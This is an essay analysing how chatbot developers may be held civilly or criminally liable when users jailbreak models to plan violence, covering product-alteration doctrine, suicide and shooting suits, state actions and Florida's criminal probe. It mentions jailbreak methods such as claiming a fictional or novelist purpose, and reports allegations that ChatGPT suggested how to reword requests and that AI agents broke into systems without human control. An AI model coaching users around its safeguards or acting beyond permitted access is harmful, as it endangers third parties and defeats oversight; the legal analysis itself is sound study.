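New York's highest court applied the alteration rule in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moving parts. The buyer cut a hole in the gate to mould beads onto a continuous cord, and a teenage worker's hand was crushed when he reached through. There was evidence that the maker should have known its customer couldn't make the beads with the gate intact. The court still ruled for the maker, reasoning that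 manufacturers don't have to design machines that nobody can abuse or whose safety features nobody can get around.

The injured worker hadn't cut the gate, so the rule can defeat a claim by an innocent victim. The case is therefore more useful to a chatbot developer than its terms of use, which Nora never accepted. A contract between the developer and her attacker can't waive her rights. The terms are only evidence of what uses the developer intended, and perhaps of what it feared. MacCarthy makes a related point about disclaimers, imagining a carmaker that announces its brakes sometimes fail and advises drivers not to rely on them.

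### Foreseeable misuse and removed machine guards

Nora replies that a maker has to guard against misuse it should have expected. Since the 1960s, courts have required car companies to consider what happens to the people inside a car in a crash, even though crashing isn't an intended use. A developer that employs people to jailbreak its own model, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and trains classifiers on known ones can hardly call a jailbreak unforeseeable. The argument is strongest when the attacker used a common trick or a widely shared prompt.

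Foreseeability alone doesn't defeat the alteration defence, which still succeeded when Reed-Prentice could have foreseen the hole in the gate. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), decided by the same New York court, is more helpful to Nora. A 17-year-old who had recently started work at a grocery store lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard but no warning against using it without one. The company later learned that many customers were removing the guards and began putting warnings on new machines.

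The court held that an alteration that defeats a design claim doesn't necessarily defeat a claim for failure to warn. A warning usually costs much less than a new design, and the maker is often in the best position to learn how people use its product after the sale. The decision doesn't mention software, and a warning would not have stopped Nora's attacker. But its reasoning suggests that a maker that learns customers are defeating a guard may have to respond inexpensively. A chatbot developer can often do better than a warning by blocking the method customers use to defeat the guard.

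Jailbreaking a chatbot differs from cutting the bolts off a machine guard in ways that mostly favour the victim. Cutting the bolts changes the machine, and the next worker faces the same danger. An ordinary jailbreak leaves the model's weights and the classifiers unchanged, so the next user gets the normal product. This makes it easier to describe the jailbreak as an input the product responded to badly than as an alteration of the product. The user also needs no outside tool, because the product is designed to take typed input.

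The most important difference is that the developer of a hosted chatbot keeps control of it. Courts protect makers from liability for later alterations partly because a maker can't monitor every machine after selling it. A hosted chatbot runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can watch for repeated failed jailbreak attempts, close the account, or quickly change the product for every customer. If the makers in the two New York cases had been able to see when a guard was being removed and shut off the machine remotely, the argument for excusing them would have been much weaker.

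The comparison still helps the developer in one respect, because jailbreaking a chatbot is as deliberate as cutting a bolt and may take more effort. But New York recognises an exception to the alteration rule where the maker purposely designed the product to be used without the safety feature. A plaintiff might argue that a chatbot trained to adopt any role fits this exception, but that would stretch it, because developers design role-play for novelists rather than as a way to switch off refusals.

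The alteration defence fits much better when a user downloads a model's weights and retrains the model to stop refusing, because that changes the product itself and the developer has no control over the altered copy.

### How OpenAI used the defence in *Raine*

The best-known use of the misuse defence is in a suicide case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages but no one acted on them.

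In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and pointed out that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It argued that the user had got around the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a character. It also cited suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, information he had found elsewhere, and the more than 100 times ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted.

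The parents' allegations undercut the misuse argument. They say that ChatGPT itself suggested claiming a fictional purpose to get an answer, which would make it odd to blame a teenager for doing so. They also say that OpenAI had instructed the model to assume that users had good intentions. A company that gives this instruction can expect some users to invent harmless purposes. OpenAI's other arguments, about the teenager's history of suicidal thoughts and use of other sources, concern causation rather than misuse, and a jury could accept them even if it thought the safeguards were poor.

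The defence would work differently against Nora. Adam Raine was the user, so a court could treat his breach of the terms as his own fault and reduce what his parents receive. Nora did nothing wrong, so a court could not reduce her damages on that ground. But the developer can blame a criminal for her injuries, and juries are likely to find the criminal far more blameworthy than a suicidal boy.

No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI's misuse defence succeeds. Many similar suits have been coordinated before one judge in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four new private suits filed there on 14 October, in addition to a dozen earlier ones from the same advocacy group. Families suing OpenAI were still waiting to learn whether it could be held legally responsible when KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, published *Families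 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on 1 December 2026.

### The suits by victims of violence

The Florida State University shooting has led to at least two suits. Joshi filed hers in federal court in May 2026 against OpenAI and the accused gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, and she has replied, among other things, that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August.

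The Tumbler Ridge litigation is larger, with 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed complaints alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, according to CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

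OpenAI first responded that the cases belong in Canada. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company filed dozens of motions in September, arguing that the cases involve British Columbia's police, schools, gun rules and mental health care, and that the witnesses and records are there. OpenAI also argued that the province's interest in the tragedy far outweighs California's interest in regulating companies based in the state. That argument is harder to make now that the province is suing in California.

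How much the cases are worth could depend on the country where the victims sue. Canada's common law provinces have no strict product liability, so the victims would have to prove negligence there. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering at roughly C$500,000 per person in today's money, while an American jury could award many times as much.

In December OpenAI also argued that it had no duty to warn the police. Judge Corley hadn't decided whether the claims are legally sound, but her 3 December order on sealing the chat logs gives some idea of how she sees the case. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as calling ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a troubled minor a "central issue". If they are, the plaintiffs may not have to rely entirely on the harder claim that OpenAI should have called the police.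 She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. That could make it easier for plaintiffs in other cases to get chat logs.

None of these suits over violence had produced a reported ruling on duty, defect or the misuse defence by early December 2026.

### Florida's suit and its request to halt new models

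State governments have also sued. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint with ten counts against five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants damages, repayment of profits, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

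The complaint covers much more than crime. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. The state cites the university shooting and Adam Raine's death as examples of the danger, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". To hold him personally liable, the state will have to show what he did or approved, because running a company doesn't normally make someone liable for all its wrongs.

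The case was in federal court for part of the summer, until a judge there sent it back to the state court, Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The judge decided which court should hear the case but did not rule on whether the claims have merit.

On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop the development of new OpenAI models until additional safety measures are in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The state wants those measures to come from third parties and wants to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. It argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

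Such an order would be hard to justify on the basis of the university shooting. A court usually grants a temporary injunction only to prevent harm that money can't repair later, and the order should fit the wrong. The shooting involved a model from early 2025, and halting new models would leave existing ones in use and might delay better safeguards. A ban on offering ChatGPT to minors fits the harm to children much more closely. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

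### The other states' suits

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. Their examples include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and delusions. Several also allege that ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to circumvent.

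OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the incidents in the complaints may all predate it. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is any safer. They have reason to be optimistic about suing together, since Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle nearly every state's claims over teenagers' use of social media.

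Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. California followed in November. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

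### Consumer deception

In a deception claim, the state argues that a company misled ordinary consumers about something that mattered to them. The state generally doesn't have to prove that anyone used the chatbot in a crime, so it can avoid most of the disputes about duty and causation that Nora faces.

The jailbreak defence is also weak against this claim. If a company told parents that its chatbot would not help with violence, and a teenager could defeat the safeguard with one sentence, the ease of the jailbreak is evidence that the statement was misleading. A developer can protect itself by being candid. Anthropic's statement that no model is likely ever to be fully jailbreak-proof would help it here, although it also helps show that misuse was foreseeable.

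Vague praise is harder to challenge in court than a precise claim. Courts often treat the word "trustworthy" as ordinary sales talk, whereas a claim that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of attacks can be proved false. The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If a Florida court counted each of 50,000 misled subscribers separately, the maximum would be $500 million. The penalties would go to the state, so a victim who wanted compensation would still have to sue the developer herself.

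Private groups can use some of these laws too. In November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than compensation. It opens with AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems without human control. This raises different issues from a jailbreak because no user had set out to defeat a safeguard.

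### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a river. The government can ask a court to order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up. In recent decades, states and cities have brought such claims against makers of tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids, with mixed results.

Courts disagree about whether selling a lawful product can be a public nuisance. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled its drugs after selling them. A California appeals court took a broader view in 2017, when it upheld an order for paint companies to help pay for removing lead paint from old houses. The companies had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

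California's attorney general has more favourable law than most, and a developer that runs its own chatbot can't easily use Johnson & Johnson's argument about control. But the state still has to identify a shared public right. A shooting wrongs particular people, and courts have often said that many private injuries don't automatically add up to a public one. The state also has to say what ending the nuisance would involve. It could ask for outside testing or better safeguards, but it can't ask a court to eliminate knowledge of bomb-making, as it might ask for old paint to be removed.

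A closer comparison may be the suits several American cities brought against Kia and Hyundai. The companies sold cars without an anti-theft device that most rivals fitted, and thefts rose sharply after videos showing how to steal the cars spread online. In 2023 a federal judge let the cities' claims go ahead, even though third parties had committed the thefts. A suit against the developer of a chatbot with a well-known jailbreak and weaker safeguards than its rivals would be similar. But the ruling came at an early stage, and it concerned a product that doesn't answer a criminal's questions.

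### Dividing fault among the user, the developer and the integrator

If Nora wins, the jury may have to divide the fault among several parties. Krook points out that in criminal law, harm can go unpunished when many people contributed and no single person seems responsible. Civil courts can handle this more easily because they can assign each party a percentage of the fault. In *Liriano*, before the case reached New York's highest court, a federal jury put 5 per cent of the fault on Hobart and 95 per cent on the grocery store. A second jury then held the teenager one-third responsible. This suggests that a company can be found liable and still bear a small share of the fault.

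A jury would probably assign most of the fault to a bomber, and even more if he had worked hard to defeat the safeguards. The developer's share should rise if it had ignored a report of the same jailbreak or kept the account open after reviewers flagged it. An integrator's share depends on what it controlled. If Nora's attacker used a homework app built on the developer's model, the jury would want to know whether the app's system prompt made the model easier to jailbreak, whether the integrator had turned off a recommended safeguard, and which company could identify him.

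Under product liability law, a company that supplies a component is normally liable if the component itself was defective, or if the company played a substantial role in fitting it into a finished product that became dangerous as a result. Applied to chatbots, this rule makes the developer responsible for a model that anyone can jailbreak in its standard form. If the model is sound until the company that builds it into a product gives it a careless system prompt, that company is mainly at fault, unless the developer helped write the prompt or failed to pass on what it knew.

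A company's percentage of the fault matters less than whether it must also pay for someone else's share. Suppose Nora's losses are $10 million: $4 million in medical bills and lost earnings, and $6 million for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 80 per cent of the fault to the bomber, who has no money, 15 per cent to the developer and 5 per cent to the integrator. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $1.5 million, the integrator owes $500,000, and Nora cannot collect the other $8 million.

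In an ordinary negligence case in California, she could collect all $4 million of her financial losses from the developer, plus 15 per cent of the $6 million, for a total of $4.9 million. The developer could then try to recover part of that from the others.

Florida law might favor Nora even more. In a 1997 case about a shooting in a shop's car park, the state's Supreme Court held that a careless company can't reduce its liability by having the jury assign part of the fault to the criminal it should have guarded against. Under that rule, the developer and the integrator would together owe Nora the full $10 million. The legislature changed the rule for owners of commercial property in 2023, but the new provision doesn't mention makers of products, so OpenAI and Joshi may argue over whether the 1997 rule still applies to a chatbot.

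The developer and the integrator can also agree in advance which of them will bear such losses. Their contract doesn't limit what Nora can claim from either, but it may decide who finally pays. If a small integrator promised to cover the developer's losses, a single attack could bankrupt it, and the developer would then have to pay its own share.

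## Holding a developer liable for aiding terrorism or another crime

A victim who sues for negligence or a defective product accuses the developer of failing to prevent harm. Victims and prosecutors can also accuse it of helping the attacker, which lawyers call aiding and abetting. This is harder to prove, because the developer must have known what it was helping with. It is also more dangerous for the company, since it can lead to a criminal conviction or, in a terrorism suit, triple damages.

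### Suits by victims of terrorism

The US Anti-Terrorism Act lets Americans sue over injuries caused by international terrorism and recover three times their losses. In 2016 Congress extended it to those who help terrorists without carrying out an attack themselves. To use this extension against a chatbot developer, a victim has to prove that:

- the attack was international terrorism, which roughly means a violent crime that seems intended to frighten a population or sway a government, and that took place mainly abroad or crossed national borders in some significant way;
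- a foreign terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised it;
- the developer aided and abetted it by knowingly providing substantial assistance, or conspired with the person who committed it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring quotes the passage on organisations, which applies only if the US government had already designated the group as terrorist when the group committed, planned or authorised the attack.

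This excludes most lone attackers, even some who act in a terrorist group's name. In 2016 a gunman who had declared his loyalty to ISIS killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. Victims sued Twitter, Facebook and Google and lost in two federal appeals courts. The court in Cincinnati ruled in 2019 that ISIS had at most inspired the gunman, which wasn't enough. The court in Atlanta ruled in 2021 that the attack wasn't international terrorism, because it had not crossed borders in any of the ways the Act requires.

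No public evidence suggests that a designated group was behind the attacks in Las Vegas, Florida, Finland or Tumbler Ridge. The Act would fit better if members of such a group jailbroke a chatbot to plan a bombing that injured Americans abroad.

### What the Supreme Court requires for aiding

The leading case, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), arose from another nightclub attack, in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in Istanbul in 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms for years, and that their algorithms had recommended ISIS content to the users most likely to be interested. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, according to the official summary on Justia.

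The Court started from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a case about a woman who lived with a burglar for five years and kept the books for his trade in stolen goods. When he killed a man during a burglary, an appeals court held her liable for the death, although she was not there. Under that decision, a helper is liable if someone else committed a wrong, the helper was generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful, and the helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether the assistance was substantial, courts consider the nature of the act, the amount and duration of the help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship to the wrongdoer, and the helper's state of mind.

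In *Taamneh* the Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. The two must show "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies knew that ISIS used their services, which was enough to show general awareness. But the family did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the Istanbul attack, or that the companies had encouraged ISIS or given it special treatment. The claim rested mainly on the companies' failure to remove ISIS users and content. The justices worried that if this were enough, a phone or email company would be liable for any crime committed by a customer it knew was a criminal and failed to cut off.

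The Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a suit by Mexico against seven American gun manufacturers. A federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly broke a gun law, for example by helping someone else break it. The Court therefore applied the criminal law of aiding, which makes its reasoning relevant to prosecutions too. It held that a helper normally has to assist a specific crime, by an act rather than a failure to act. A merchant isn't liable merely for knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

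The Supreme Court's example of a seller who went further was Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy convicted of helping a small-town doctor distribute morphine illegally. The pharmacy sold the doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed. It offered him discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the authorities warned that it was supplying doctors who broke the law.

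Some of the Court's reasons for rejecting Mexico's claim wouldn't protect a chatbot developer. Mexico never named the dealers who had sold guns illegally, whereas the victim of a crime that a chatbot helped with can usually identify the user, the conversation and the crime. The gun makers also sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, while a developer that runs its own chatbot serves the user directly. A developer whose model reached the criminal through an integrator would be closer to the gun makers' position.

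Other parts of the decision greatly help developers. The Court refused to infer criminal intent from the design of military-style rifles, because many law-abiding people buy them too. A developer could likewise argue that many law-abiding people use role-play. The Court also held that failing to make serial numbers harder to remove was not assistance, and a developer would compare leaving out a classifier to that failure.

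The latest of these rulings is the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that particular connections were being used for piracy in roughly two years. It cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other record companies $1 billion. The Court threw out the finding that Cox had contributed to the piracy, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe copyright. The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service was "tailored" to it, meaning that it had no significant lawful use.

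Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule was too narrow. In her view, courts can sometimes infer intent from what a defendant knew. In her example, a person who hands someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, can be liable for helping even without wanting anyone shot. Cox's knowledge of its customers was much less specific.

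*Cox* is a copyright decision and doesn't replace the test for aiding terrorism. A developer would still cite it as evidence that the Court is reluctant to hold a general service liable for what its customers do, even after thousands of warnings.

### Whether a tailored answer is assistance

A chatbot's answer resembles assistance more than a recommendation feed does. A feed selects content that other people made, using the same method for terrorist propaganda as for cooking videos. A chatbot writes new text for one user, and if the user describes a target and a weapon, the answer may be about that attack. The chat log may also contain facts that were missing in *Taamneh*, such as planning and encouragement. Several of the *Halberstam* factors could therefore favour a victim, especially if the chatbot gave a lot of help over several months.

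The developer can reply that its chatbot tailors answers for everybody, including people who want a recipe or a cover letter. It treats terrorists no differently, except perhaps by refusing them more often. The chatbot is also not a "tailored" service in the sense used in *Cox*, since it has many lawful uses.

The victim will have much more difficulty proving the developer's state of mind. The social media companies knew that ISIS was using their platforms, but a chatbot developer may never have heard of the user, and its employees may not have read any of the conversation. If the user jailbroke the chatbot by claiming to be a novelist, the user lied about the most important fact, the purpose of the request. Courts balance knowledge against assistance, so detailed help with an attack should reduce how much knowledge the victim has to prove, but the victim must still prove some.

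A victim would have the strongest case if employees had read the user's plans, understood them and kept the account open while the chatbot continued to help. The developer would cite *Taamneh*, where the plaintiffs couldn't identify any duty to cut off customers who used a service for crime. But it would be hard to say the developer merely stood by when its chatbot kept writing answers. Under Justice Sotomayor's approach, the court would also consider how certain the employees were that an attack would follow, and reviewers usually see only a possibility.

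In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the account its staff had reviewed. The ban makes it hard to argue that the company consciously took part in the attack, even if a jury thinks it was careless not to call the police.

Nora, the passer-by injured by a bomb, doesn't need the Anti-Terrorism Act to sue the developer for aiding her attacker. Many states allow such claims for ordinary torts, even when no terrorist organisation is involved. But courts generally require the helper to have known about the wrongdoing, so her negligence claim remains easier to prove.

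### Criminal charges for aiding

To convict someone of aiding a crime, the state must prove that they took an active step to help and intended the crime to succeed. Two federal prosecutions of companies whose customers broke the law ended very differently.

In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements, and charged seven people involved in running it. Just Security describes the evidence that staff edited the advertisements to remove explicit offers of sex for money before publishing them. Staff also coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderation. Backpage's chief executive and its sales director pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted three other executives, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, who was convicted only of money laundering. The jury acquitted two lower-ranking managers.

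Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. They alleged that federal agencies and Congress had warned the company repeatedly and that it kept delivering for some pharmacies after their owners were arrested. UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial. The government dropped the case after four days without explaining why. The judge had doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended anyone to distribute drugs illegally. He had also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with the company regularly but never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy.

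Just Security draws three tests of intent from the contrast. A dropped case sets no precedent, but the tests are consistent with what the Supreme Court has said about aiding.

**Granularity** is how detailed and specific the help was. Backpage's staff rewrote individual advertisements, while FedEx carried sealed boxes. A chatbot's output can be even more detailed than Backpage's edits, which makes these cases attractive to prosecutors. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT suggested how to reword requests, which would resemble Backpage's coaching of advertisers. But Backpage's employees decided to coach them, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have decided that ChatGPT should give such advice. To use detailed output as evidence of intent, prosecutors would have to trace it to a person's decision.

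**Who benefits** concerns whether the company did something for criminals that it didn't do for other customers. FedEx gave the pharmacies its ordinary service, but advice on disguising an offer of prostitution is useful only to people who want to make one. Most features of a general chatbot would pass this test easily, including those that jailbreaks exploit, because lawful users need them too. Novelists use role-play, for example, and programmers use help finding flaws in code.

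**Business strategy** covers the customers a company set out to win. Backpage pursued the market for prostitution advertisements when its rival Craigslist left it. The online pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business. WormGPT is the clearest chatbot equivalent of Backpage, since its seller promoted it on hacking forums in 2023 as a tool without the usual restrictions. A mainstream developer would come closer to liability if internal messages showed that it left a jailbreak unfixed because the people using it were paying customers.

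A jailbreak is usually evidence that the developer did not intend to help the crime. The company spent money to prevent this kind of help, its terms prohibited the use, and the user had to defeat the safeguard to get an answer. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court gave similar weight to the fact that the provider had warned and suspended customers. The inference disappears if the safeguard was a sham, for example because managers knew it never worked and kept it only to show regulators.

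Under the federal ban on material support for terrorism, anyone who knowingly gives a designated terrorist group money, training or expert advice can go to prison, even if the help was meant for something peaceful. However, the helper must know that the group is designated or engages in terrorism. A developer that doesn't know who is using its chatbot lacks this knowledge, though one that deliberately avoided finding out might still be liable.

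One employee of a company may know about a jailbreak while another knows that a particular user is planning an attack. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Courts have been less willing to combine different employees' states of mind into a criminal intent, so this argument is more useful for crimes that require only knowledge than for aiding, which requires intent.

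### When ignoring warnings becomes reckless

Prosecutors can avoid having to prove intent by charging a crime that requires only recklessness, such as some forms of manslaughter. They then accuse the company itself of causing a death by ignoring a serious risk.

Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in 1978 when their Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in a crash. Prosecutors argued that Ford knew the tank was dangerous and put savings ahead of safety. Because the state's law on reckless homicide by companies was new, the trial centred on whether Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair cars in the 41 days before the crash. The jury acquitted Ford. A prosecutor in a jailbreak case might face a similar dispute about how quickly the developer should have acted after learning of the danger.

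Arizona prosecutors didn't charge Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. They found no basis for criminal liability, although federal investigators later reported that the car's software didn't account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, was charged and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case suggests that prosecutors may prefer to charge the person closest to the death, which in a shooting is the gunman rather than the chatbot's developer.

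*People v. Knoller* (2007) shows how strong the evidence may need to be. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. People had told her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them without muzzles until they killed a neighbour in the hallway. California's Supreme Court held that a murder charge of this kind requires that the defendant knew she was endangering someone's life. Knowing that someone might be seriously hurt is not enough, but the defendant doesn't have to think that death is highly probable. A lower court later reinstated Knoller's murder conviction.

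Just Security concludes that a developer might face comparable exposure if it received repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific and imminent serious harm, and chose not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. Knowing only that people jailbreak chatbots would not be enough, since every developer knows that.

Suppose police tell a developer they have arrested two men who used the same published jailbreak to get bomb instructions. An engineer writes a fix that would take two days to install and block few harmless requests. A manager reads the police report and postpones the fix for a month to avoid delaying a product launch. In the third week, another man uses the jailbreak to build a bomb that kills someone. Nobody at the company wanted the bombing, so a charge of aiding would fail. A charge based on recklessness would be much stronger, because the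 company knew of the specific danger and had an easy way to reduce it. If the only warning had been an unread email from a stranger, there would be little evidence that anyone had consciously ignored the risk.

A jailbreak is a much weaker defence to a charge of recklessness than to a charge of aiding. The safeguard shows that the company didn't want the crime, but the company knew the safeguard wasn't working if it had reports of users defeating it.

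Even a reckless developer can argue that the user's decision to kill was the real cause of the death, an argument Knoller could not make about her dogs. The closest precedent may be the case of James and Jennifer Crumbley, whose 15-year-old son killed four students at a Michigan high school in 2021. They had bought him a gun, and on the morning of the attack they saw his violent drawings but left him at school. Juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter in 2024. But the Crumbleys were dealing with one boy they knew well, and parents have a legal duty to control their children, whereas developers have no established duty to control their users.

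### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida is testing these theories on OpenAI. On 21 April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether the company was responsible for the Florida State University shooting (Schneider 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). His prosecutors had already reviewed the accused man's questions to ChatGPT about weapons and timing (Michigan Public 2026, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*).

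The state's theory relies on a Florida law under which anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said a person who had given ChatGPT's answers would be charged as a principal in first-degree murder. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* also quotes him as calling an investigation of a language model "uncharted territory".

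The comparison with a person leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. Florida juries are normally told to convict a helper only if the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed. A person who had read all the messages and wanted the attack to succeed would be guilty, but the chatbot's answers alone don't show that anyone at OpenAI did both.

Even if a court treated ChatGPT as a guilty person, prosecutors would still have to connect its guilt to OpenAI. Just Security expects courts eventually to consider whether companies should be liable for AI systems as they are for employees. A company is liable for an employee's crime only if the employee meant it partly to benefit the company. A chatbot that answers users is doing the job the company gave it, but it is hard to see how helping a gunman was intended to benefit OpenAI.

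In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the civil suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information for a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That argument would be at least as strong in a criminal court, where the state has to prove more.

The subpoena shows what prosecutors were looking for. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), lists its demands:

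- all policies and training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with and reporting crimes to the police;
- charts naming OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting, and lists of everyone who worked on ChatGPT;
- everything the company had publicly released about the shooting.

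The policies could show which dangers OpenAI had anticipated, and the charts could show who was responsible for dealing with them. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) suggests that the state wants to show that OpenAI knew of a risk, made design choices despite it, and told the public something different. It compares this to evidence in a New Mexico civil case, where a jury found Meta liable after hearing that the company had been warned repeatedly about harm to children on its platforms.

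The published list of requested records doesn't include staff emails, reviewers' notes or records of how ChatGPT's safeguards were set on the day. Policies alone can't show that anyone knew about this user or chose to ignore a particular danger. If those records don't exist or contain nothing incriminating, the state will probably struggle to prove even recklessness.

In September Uthmeier said his office was still investigating how much executives had known about the chatbot's behaviour and how involved they were, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). No charges against OpenAI or its staff had been reported by early December 2026.

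### The criminal penalties Florida has proposed

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would make such prosecutions easier. It would make a company liable when an AI product it owns, distributes or controls participates in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face fines, outside monitoring and suspension from operating in the state. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that a court could also order them to compensate victims.

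These penalties address the problem, which Uthmeier acknowledged, that the state can't imprison a company. Monitoring could be particularly useful because an outsider with access to test results could check whether the company had fixed the weakness.

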